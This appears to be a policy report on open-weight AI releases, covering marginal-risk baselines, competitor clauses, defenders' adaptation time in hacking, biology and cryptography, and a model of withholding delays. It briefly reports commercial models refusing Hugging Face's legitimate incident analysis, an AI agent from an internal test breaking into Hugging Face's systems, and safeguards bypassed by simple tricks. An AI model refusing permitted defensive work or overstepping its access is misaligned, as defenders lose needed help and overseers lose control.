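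The right comparison for a new open model is with existing open models, because someone who wants a model without safeguards can already download those and keep using them. A model no more capable than its rivals could still add risk if it were easier to run or customise, or if it handled images and sound when they did not, so Thinking Machines considered those features too.

Thinking Machines' public account is harder to check than OpenAI's. It gives conclusions without scores and does not name the open models the company compared against, so a reader cannot tell how large a difference the company would have considered material. Thinking Machines also expects its reasoning to weaken as its models approach the frontier, because fewer open models will be as capable.

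### From test scores to help for novices

Both companies mostly tested the models' own capabilities, but marginal uplift concerns what people can do with them. Researchers can measure that directly in a human uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with a model and another with ordinary resources such as the internet. Zhang lists such trials among the three main ways to evaluate misuse, along with automated tests and experts' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour.

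Two studies from early 2024, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found that language models gave people little more access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Their age makes them weak evidence about current models. Information may also not be the main obstacle. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that someone with better information may still lack a laboratory or dangerous materials. A high score on a biology test can therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice.

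Test results can indicate danger more reliably than they can rule it out. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer whose open-weight model matched Opus 4.6 in biology would face the same uncertainty but could not monitor users or withdraw the model.

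A trial that compares a new model only with the internet would not be enough to decide whether to release it, because it measures the help from AI as a whole. To find the marginal uplift of an open release, researchers would need a third group that uses the best open model already available. Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a harmless stand-in task with the internet alone, 25 per cent with the existing open model and 27 per cent with the new one. The new model's uplift over the internet is 17 percentage points, but its marginal uplift is only 2 points.

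Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the 17-point difference, and about 7,500 in each to detect the 2-point one. A developer could hardly run a trial that large for every release, so "no significant added risk" will often mean that the trial was too small to detect an increase.

### How small additions accumulate

Increases in misuse risk that are too small to measure individually can still matter if developers keep adding them. Suppose the open models available today cause 100 units of expected harm a year, and a regulator approves any release that raises the current total by no more than 10 per cent. After n releases that each add the full 10 per cent, the expected annual harm is 100 × 1.1ⁿ units.

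| Releases so far | Expected harm a year | Increase from the latest release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 25 | 1,083 | 10% | 983% |

Every release passes because the regulator compares it with a baseline that the previous release raised, so the rule never limits total harm. With one release a month, harm more than doubles in eight months and grows more than tenfold in just over two years. A fixed limit of 150 units would have blocked the fifth release, even though it increased harm by no larger a percentage than each of the four before it.

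Risk can build up over a series of releases even if each one adds only a little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk. Wallace and colleagues similarly warned that, under their own method, a series of open releases could reach High or even higher levels without any one of them making a clear jump, so they wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well.

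A trailing-frontier policy slows this process but does not stop it, because open models may still reach today's frontier after the lag, however dangerous that frontier is. Total risk stays level only if defences improve as fast as the models, which is why Marks tied release to the state of defences. The *International AI Safety Report* also notes that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve.

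A developer can avoid the moving baseline by comparing every model with the same fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use. This makes their conclusions hard to compare, because a model that looks dangerous compared with the technology of 2023 can look harmless compared with last month's releases.

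Once rivals have published models above the limit, however, a fixed baseline also blocks releases that would give misusers nothing new. In the example, if others had already pushed harm to 161 units, refusing an equivalent model would not bring it back to 150. Regulators therefore need both a comparison with the fixed baseline, to judge whether total harm is tolerable, and a comparison with current models, to judge how much one more release would change it.

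### What developers' safety rules allow when a rival goes first

Several large AI companies include comparisons with competitors in their safety frameworks, their published rules for handling dangerous models. Williams and colleagues found 13 such frameworks in October 2025, at least six of which referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

| Company | Version | What the company may take into account |
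|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | A rival that passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Help beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Help beyond published research and existing tools |
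| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe would happen without this particular model |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to show this. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

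Anthropic has gone further in accepting this reasoning, but with more scrutiny. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that total risk depends on every developer and that pausing alone could leave the least careful ones in front. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about them and how this affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. But for the most serious chemical and biological weapons, the policy suggests a fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

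Meta has moved towards a fixed baseline. Its 2025 rules tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which almost no model could do once a rival had published something similar. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, mainly tests whether a model would contribute substantially to one. For cyberattacks, it compares the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so a rival's release does not change the result.

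Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply the competitor clauses reliably. A company would have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, but developers struggle to measure even their own models and often keep their safeguards secret. Even then, total misuse would stay the same only if criminals already knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. Some criminals might not know which model is most dangerous and use the best-known one. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

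They also describe a worker who develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. Similarly, each of two equally dangerous open models appears to add no risk when the other is available, even though the public would be safer if neither were available.

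The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* adds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. If they contribute equally, each is responsible for between a tenth and a third of the risk, which is not negligible when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

Open releases are particularly likely to trigger these clauses because users can remove an open model's safeguards, which makes it easy for a closed developer to claim that its own are stronger. One open release could lead several closed developers to relax their protections at once. A closed developer that regrets this can restore its safeguards, but a developer that published weights because a rival had done so cannot take them back.

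## How much time defenders need in each domain

Holding back a model's weights limits misuse only if people use the delay to build defences. Some defences take days to put in place and others take decades, so a delay that is long enough to prepare for one danger can be almost useless against another.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the limited period in which people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. Toner was arguing against indefinite efforts to stop dangerous models from spreading. She reasoned that any given ability soon becomes cheap to reproduce, so a government would have to watch more and more people and would still become less able to contain it.

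Toner therefore supported delaying open releases to give defenders more time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work on adapting to dangerous abilities, alongside attempts to limit those abilities. Defenders can also gain time by predicting an ability before any model has it. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

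### From a lag to a share of protected systems

During the buffer, defenders have to notice the danger, build a defence and deploy it to everyone who needs it. Suppose noticing and building together take b months, and each system then waits m months on average for its protection. If every unprotected system has the same chance of getting the defence each month, the share still unprotected when the weights come out after L months is

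share unprotected = e^(−(L − b)/m)

as long as L is longer than b. The table shows the easiest case, b = 0, in which the defence is ready on the day the ability first appears.

| Average wait for protection (m) | Unprotected after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 10% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 12 months | 72% | 56% | 37% | 14% |
| 36 months | 89% | 82% | 72% | 51% |

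Protecting 90 per cent of systems takes 2.3 times the average wait, m. That is seven months if m is 3 months, which is about as long as open models have recently trailed the frontier in hacking, and almost seven years if m is 36 months. A slow start also leaves many more systems exposed when the lag is short. If defenders need three months to notice the danger and build a defence, the share of systems unprotected after four months rises from 26 to 72 per cent, even with the fastest deployment in the table.

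The formula gives every system the same chance of being protected each month. In practice, the last systems are often the hardest to reach because they are old or neglected, so this assumption can underestimate how long defenders need.

The same percentage can also mean very different amounts of danger. If 10 per cent of hospitals lack a software update, criminals can attack those hospitals but not the rest. If 10 per cent of the companies that make DNA to order don't check their customers, a criminal can order from one of them, and the checks at the other 90 per cent achieve little.

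### Hacking: finding flaws and writing patches

Computer security already has a customary buffer. Under responsible disclosure, researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Google's security team, Project Zero, popularised the 90-day window, which rests partly on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The security expert Himanshu Anand thinks language models now find flaws too quickly for that assumption to hold, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

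Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer deliberately. Anthropic started it on 7 April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners that maintain important software. Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical.

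Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how fast a well-prepared team can turn such findings into patches. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single release. In all of April 2026 it shipped 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to better models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

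Open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers, have had a harder time. Anthropic has scanned over a thousand of them with its models. The figures that Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard show how many findings had reached each stage by 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
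| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 per cent of what Anthropic had reported to them. They need two weeks on average to patch one serious bug, so the delay comes mostly from the number of reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. At the pace since April, roughly 90 patches a month, maintainers would take about four years to work through the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived. This estimate is probably too high, because some reports need no patch and many are recent, but it is far above the three-month average in the table.

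Critics dispute how much the project has achieved. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws in Anthropic's May report had patches, and that outsiders had to take the company's word for the rest. Anthropic had already said that publishing details would put people at risk until they updated their software.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, and only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had exploited. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traced the gap between 217 and 629 to different counting methods. The 217 figure covers entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 figure includes patches that maintainers released without answering the report. The larger figure better reflects how many flaws are gone. As KIberblick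 also points out, VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

VulnCheck's complaint about wasted effort is more persuasive. Maintainers of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19 as not security flaws, rated six low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Each false alarm takes time that a maintainer could spend on a real flaw, so giving defenders a stronger model can lengthen the building stage if nobody helps them sort the results.

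Companies fixing their own code have moved much faster. Customers of a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. They could change the code without having to persuade a volunteer.

### Hacking: getting patches to users

A patch protects a device only after it is installed. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a company's devices. That corresponds to an average wait of about three days.

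Most organisations are far slower. CyberScoop reports that the telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knew attackers were already using. In 2025, the median time to patch such a flaw completely was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent.

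If patching followed the formula, a median of 43 days would mean an average wait of about two months, with 14 per cent of systems still unpatched after four months and almost none after a year. Verizon's 26 per cent shows that patching does not follow the formula, probably because the median covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching. A government that based a release rule on the median would get much less protection than it expected.

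In June 2026, CISA responded to the threat from AI by ordering federal agencies to patch the most urgent flaws within three days. The order ranks flaws by whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency, only 1 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. Ranking flaws makes such a short deadline feasible, but only when a patch already exists.

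Hospitals, water companies and ports have particular trouble patching their systems. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) observe that they often lack security staff and run old systems that they cannot easily switch off. They also have good reason to test patches before installing them. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down computers at airports around the world. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install them. They cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals alone.

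### What happened to Firefox after the buffer

Attackers have become much faster at using patches too. A published patch reveals which part of a program was faulty, so anyone who has not yet installed it becomes an easier target. Defenders once had weeks to install a patch before attacks began. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws. When Xiao and colleagues gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, it built working attacks for eight of them, the first in under an hour. For Windows, it built eight attacks from 21 patches, at about $2,000 each.

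Firefox is especially exposed because Mozilla publishes its code, including fixes that it has not yet shipped to users. In the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap between publishing a fix and shipping it was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved from roughly monthly to weekly updates.

By the autumn of 2026, criminals no longer needed access to Mythos Preview to exploit this gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe using Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at Epoch AI to attack the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. They based the attacks on fixes that Mozilla had published but not shipped, and succeeded against all six versions. A user could have lost passwords and private files just by visiting a malicious web page.

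Each attack took less than 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues had first spent over $100,000 on setup and testing, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first success. They spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, which failed, but they warned that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. No company that hosted GLM-5.3 blocked the work. This fits an earlier test by Fasano and colleagues, in which simple tricks got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

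Mozilla used its buffer about as well as anyone could expect. It had early access to the strongest model, fixed hundreds of old flaws and shortened its update cycle, yet all six versions were still vulnerable. A lag gives defenders time to clear a backlog of old flaws, but as long as people write software, defenders will also have to get each new fix to users before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals. For these attacks, doing that matters more than how many months pass before a model's release. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it, even if users install updates no faster.

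### Biology

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that attackers could have a large advantage over defenders in biology. Capable models might quickly help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example of defence was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccines and organised their distribution.

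Covid vaccines took less than a year to develop. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December. Deployment took much longer. By January 2022, about half of the world's population had completed a first course, but in the poorest countries only about one person in ten had received at least one dose. If the formula applied, reaching half of the world in 13 months would mean an average wait of about 19 months. Amodei's claim therefore holds for the whole task, though manufacturing and delivery took most of the time.

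Delaying the release of weights would not necessarily give vaccine developers a head start on a new virus, because they need its sequence to begin, and nobody has the sequence of a virus that a criminal has not made yet. For a known danger such as smallpox, governments can stockpile vaccine during the delay. For a new one, they can only prepare things that work against many diseases. Toner's suggestions include broad antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine, factories that can switch quickly to a new product, and stocks of protective equipment. A government could buy masks within months, but researchers have been trying to develop a universal flu vaccine for decades without success.

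The main technical work on DNA screening was done quickly and finished long ago, but deployment has been slow. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Several large suppliers agreed to do this in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2023 executive order led to stricter rules for researchers with federal funding. In May 2025, another order required officials to replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the end of 2025, US law still did not require every supplier to screen. Amodei's "multi-year" estimate is too optimistic for DNA screening.

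Disease surveillance falls between the two. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began a national programme to test sewage for the Covid virus in September 2020, and about two years later it covered roughly 40 per cent of the population. At that pace, the average wait for coverage is about four years. The programme searched for known viruses, so it could easily have missed an engineered one. Surveillance does not protect anybody by itself, but it lets doctors and vaccine makers start earlier.

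Because average waits are between one and a half and four years, a lag of four to seven months, or even a year, would leave most people unprotected. A short delay could still help, because officials could use even a few months to buy equipment or tighten screening. But the buffer that Toner identified for known pathogens began well over a year ago, so it is already possible to judge how governments have used it, and they used the first months badly on DNA screening.

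### Cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, can take even longer to repair. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that weaknesses the companies had found posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, had shared them with the US government, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

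How much time defenders need depends on what an attack breaks. Anthropic has reported an attack by Claude that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was never in wide use, so engineers can choose another scheme. If an attack broke a method that banks, phones and governments rely on, engineers would have to agree on a replacement, add it to their software and find every place that still used the old method. In some cases they would also have to replace hardware.

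The move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers shows how long defenders can need. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidate methods in 2016 and published its first three standards eight years later, in August 2024. Its draft plan that year called for people to stop using the older methods by 2035, which allowed eleven years for deployment. If 90 per cent of systems switched by the end of 2035, the average wait would be about five years, and 82 per cent of systems would still be unprotected one year after the standards came out.

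Web traffic can switch to post-quantum encryption much faster than old bank machines or industrial equipment can. A few companies control the main browsers and the largest web services, so they can update both ends of a connection without asking users to do anything, while nobody has that kind of control over those machines. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled already used post-quantum encryption.

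Marks's example from cryptography, the SHA-1 hash function, is misleading because Google's 90 days of notice in 2017 came near the end of a long migration. Researchers had published the first serious attack in 2005, and Chrome had stopped accepting websites' SHA-1 certificates a month before Google announced its own attack. Even so, NIST later gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1, 25 years after the 2005 attack. Ninety days was enough for Google to publish its method responsibly, but not for everyone to replace SHA-1.

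Someone can also record encrypted messages now and read them when an attack becomes available, so switching to a new encryption method protects only messages sent after the switch. A written description of an attack can be used without the model that found it, so a developer that withholds a model's weights but lets the finding leak gives defenders no extra time.

### A deadline or proof of readiness

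Marks and Ngo both recognised that defences take time, but Marks wanted proof that defenders were ready before release, however long that took, while Ngo wanted a fixed delay.

The history of DNA screening supports Ngo's worry about endless delay. Under Marks's rule, a developer whose model made screening essential could wait more than fifteen years to release it because governments had not made suppliers adopt an existing method. The people responsible for the delay would lose nothing unless governments fined them, as Marks suggested.

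But time can also pass without anyone building a defence. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of China, which kept Covid largely under control for about two years. When it ended its restrictions, many elderly people were still unvaccinated, and its vaccines were less effective than the best Western ones. A large wave of deaths followed. A fixed waiting period for AI could likewise end without adequate defences in place.

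A commenter on Marks's post doubted that even a requirement for defences to be ready before release would hold. The commenter predicted that people who want to publish a model would say four years is surely enough to build a biological defence, then push for release after four years even though the defence didn't exist. They might also invent a plan that only looked protective. The commenter also objected that a two-year gap between open and closed models would give defenders two years for every dangerous ability, whether or not they could realistically prepare in that time. Toner feared that several threats could arrive within a few years and overwhelm people who might have coped with one.

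A deadline works fairly well for software flaws because one company can usually write the patch, and its reputation suffers if it doesn't. With an AI model, those who must act include hospital managers, DNA suppliers and health ministries. Most of the harm from missing the deadline would fall on the public, so the deadline puts less pressure on them to act.

The case for a fixed period is strongest for the backlog of software flaws, since well-run teams can fix hundreds in a few weeks and each patch is useful even if others are missing. The case is much weaker for DNA screening and cryptography, where a year would almost certainly be too short to finish the work. A regulator could at least check readiness in those two domains, by placing test orders with DNA suppliers or scanning the internet for systems that still use an old encryption method, but nobody can run a comparable test of a vaccine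 against a virus that does not exist yet.

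## A model of who is delayed when weights are withheld

The estimates of how long defenders need leave out people who get the same capability another way before the weights are released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes these people in a mathematical model of the release decision. It starts from the premise that withholding an AI model delays only those who have no substitute for it. If a hostile intelligence service can steal the weights or train an equivalent model while a volunteer who maintains important software has to wait, withholding may hurt the volunteer more.

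### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the money and expertise to look for a substitute when a model's weights are withheld. Casual attackers mostly don't look for one, but more of them appear when a capable model becomes easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software and other systems.

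A developer has finished a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and can choose one of four policies:

- Controlled access: keep the model closed and decide who may use it.
- Defender-first window: give the model to selected defenders, then publish the weights after a period τ. This is a form of staged release.
- Safeguarded open weights: publish at once, with default safeguards against misuse.
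- Minimally restricted open weights: publish at once with few safeguards.

Commey assumes that skilled adversaries remove the safeguards but many casual attackers do not. In the baseline case, safeguards prevent 62 per cent of casual misuse and make the model 13 per cent less useful to defenders. The 62 per cent figure will be too high if copies without safeguards circulate.

While the developer withholds the model, skilled adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random time. Commey gives each group a constant rate, λ, so someone still without a substitute is as likely to find one in the next month as they were in the first. The average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. The rates for independent routes to a substitute add up. For example, 0.50 for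 theft and 0.45 for a rival's release would together give 0.95.

### What release adds for each group

Suppose the model gives whoever uses it an amount of capability q. If the developer publishes the weights today, a person has q at any later time t. If the developer withholds them, the same person has q at time t only if they have found a substitute by then, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt). On average, release therefore adds

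q − q(1 − e^(−λt)) = q·e^(−λt)

In other words, release makes a difference only in the cases where the person would still have been waiting. With Commey's baseline rates, and if casual attackers have almost no way to get a substitute, it adds the following amounts:

| Time after the decision | Skilled adversaries | Defenders | Casual attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.73q | 0.79q | Nearly q |
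| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | Nearly q |
| 2 years | 0.15q | 0.25q | Nearly q |

Defenders gain more from release than skilled adversaries do because defenders are slower to find substitutes. But casual attackers gain the most, so this result alone is not an argument for release. The case for release also depends on how much harm or protection each group produces with the capability it gains.

Whether release adds more for adversaries or for defenders depends on how fast each group finds substitutes. In one of Commey's other examples, adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, release has added 0.82q for adversaries and 0.22q for defenders.

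Those rates may be closer to what happens under a trailing-frontier policy. A developer who withholds weights can still sell access to the closed model, which gives most defenders a near substitute on the first day. Filters and monitoring, meanwhile, hinder adversaries. The baseline rates fit a model like Claude Mythos Preview better, because only selected partners could use it at first.

Closed models sometimes fail defenders, however. In July 2026, an AI agent from one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. As Commey recounts, Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This is one case, and nobody has measured how often such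 refusals happen.

### The chance that defenders finish first

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately, but this access protects nobody until they deploy a defence. Commey gives deployment its own constant rate, μ, so it takes 1/μ years on average. The window works if defenders finish deploying before skilled adversaries get a substitute and before the public release at time τ.

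The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up the results for every moment until τ gives the probability of success:

P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt)·e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor, μ/(μ + λ), is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The second factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. The table gives the results for Commey's baseline λ of 0.95 and several deployment speeds.

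| Average deployment time | μ a year | 4-month window | 12-month window | 24-month window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 65% | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| About 5 months | 2.5 | 50% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| 12 months | 1 | 25% | 44% | 50% | 51% |
| 36 months | 0.33 | 9% | 19% | 24% | 26% |

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, and the fast end of the main range tested is 4. Even at μ = 4, no window can succeed more than 81 per cent of the time. Extending the window from 4 to 12 months raises the chance of success from 65 to 80 per cent. If adversaries could not get a substitute, the same extension would raise it from 74 to 98 per cent. Substitutes therefore make long windows much less valuable, and a second year adds almost nothing unless deployment is slow.

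Faster deployment often helps more than a longer delay. If defenders take 12 months on average, a 4-month window succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Keeping the window open forever would raise that to 51 per cent, but cutting the average deployment time to 3 months would raise it to 65 per cent. When deployment takes three years, as it easily can for biological defences, even a permanent window fails about three times in four.

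The baseline probably overstates defenders' chances in hacking. Skilled adversaries wait 13 months on average in Commey's model, but open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier in hacking by only four to seven months. If the average wait were six months, defenders who need three months on average would succeed 58 per cent of the time with a four-month window, and at most 67 per cent of the time however long the window.

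### When release beats control

Commey also asks when publishing the weights is better for society than keeping the model under control permanently. To answer this, Commey adds up benefits and harms over time, counting later ones less, at a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year.

In the simplest version, harm rises in proportion to adversaries' capability. If the developer publishes the weights, skilled adversaries have the model immediately, however quickly they could have found a substitute. If the developer withholds the weights, adversaries have a substitute for a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted future. At the baseline rates, this fraction is 73 per cent for adversaries and 67 per cent for defenders. As adversaries find substitutes faster, withholding the weights prevents less of their harm, but defenders lose as much as before.

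Let θ be the net cost to society of choosing release over control if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm they would do with immediate access. Release then beats control when λ/(λ + ρ) is greater than θ, which is the same as

λ > ρ·θ/(1 − θ)

If θ is 0.75, release is better when adversaries would need less than about 11 months on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, the cutoff falls to about four months. If θ is 1 or more, control is always better. This can happen when casual misuse is severe or when being unable to recall the weights does great harm. If θ is below zero, the benefits of openness are so large that release is always better.

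A similar result holds in software security. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) models a contest between software companies, their users and a hacker, and finds that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when hackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Secrecy gives users little protection from a hacker who can easily find flaws without help.

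### What the scans show

To compare all four policies, Commey used a more complicated version of the model in which a large gap between adversaries and defenders does disproportionate harm. With the baseline numbers, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access came third and minimally restricted release last. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

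Commey then varied 13 inputs at once, in 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 44 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 7 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities, since nobody knows which combinations are realistic. They also change a lot with the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 8 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32 per cent with wider ones.

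The scans are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in 25 per cent of cases with the slowest adversaries and 13 per cent with the fastest. The level of casual misuse had a much larger effect. Controlled access was best in under 3 per cent of cases when casual misuse was lowest and 38 per cent when it was highest. The number of people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get may therefore matter more than the race against states and organised criminals. That number is also one of the quantities that Commey says nobody has measured.

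None of the model's inputs are estimated from data. Commey calls the baseline values illustrative and lists what a regulator would have to measure first, including how long each group takes to get a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. The formula for the window also doesn't account for defences that don't work or selected defenders who leak the model.

Commey also acknowledges that the model treats access as all or nothing. A real substitute may handle only some tasks. GLM-5.2, for instance, matched recent closed models on short hacking tasks but got stuck partway through a long attack, so it would have been an adequate substitute for only some criminals.

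The most important limitation is the assumption that each group finds substitutes independently. When a rival publishes comparable weights, everyone gets a substitute on the same day, including the casual attackers who were assumed to have none. If such releases arrive at random, with an average wait of six months, then after a year publishing the original model would have added only about 0.14q for casual attackers, instead of nearly q. This weakens the main argument against release, but only while rivals keep publishing.

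### Lessons from software disclosure

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of a similar timing problem. A public body that knows about a software flaw decides how long to keep it secret, and the software company decides when to release a patch. The company typically patches later than would be best for society, so the public body should shorten the secret period to make it patch sooner. A longer period also does not always lead to a better patch.

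The defenders in Commey's model, by contrast, work at the same speed whether they have four months or two years. If deadlines do make people work faster, his formula overstates the value of long windows. For example, defenders who need 12 months on average have a 44 per cent chance of success in a 12-month window. If halving the window made them work twice as fast, their chance would rise to 52 per cent. This supports Ngo's preference for a fixed period wherever a deadline puts pressure on the people building the defence.

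Disclosure periods have worked for software partly because attackers seldom find the same flaw in time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 per cent of privately held flaws each year. With that rediscovery rate and Commey's baseline μ of 2.5, an unlimited window would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. Replacing the rediscovery rate with Commey's rate for adversaries lowers the figure to 72 per cent.

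AI may make software flaws more like Commey's case. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents can now rediscover flaws cheaply and turn patches into attacks within hours. This effect is not yet clear in public records, where Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack.

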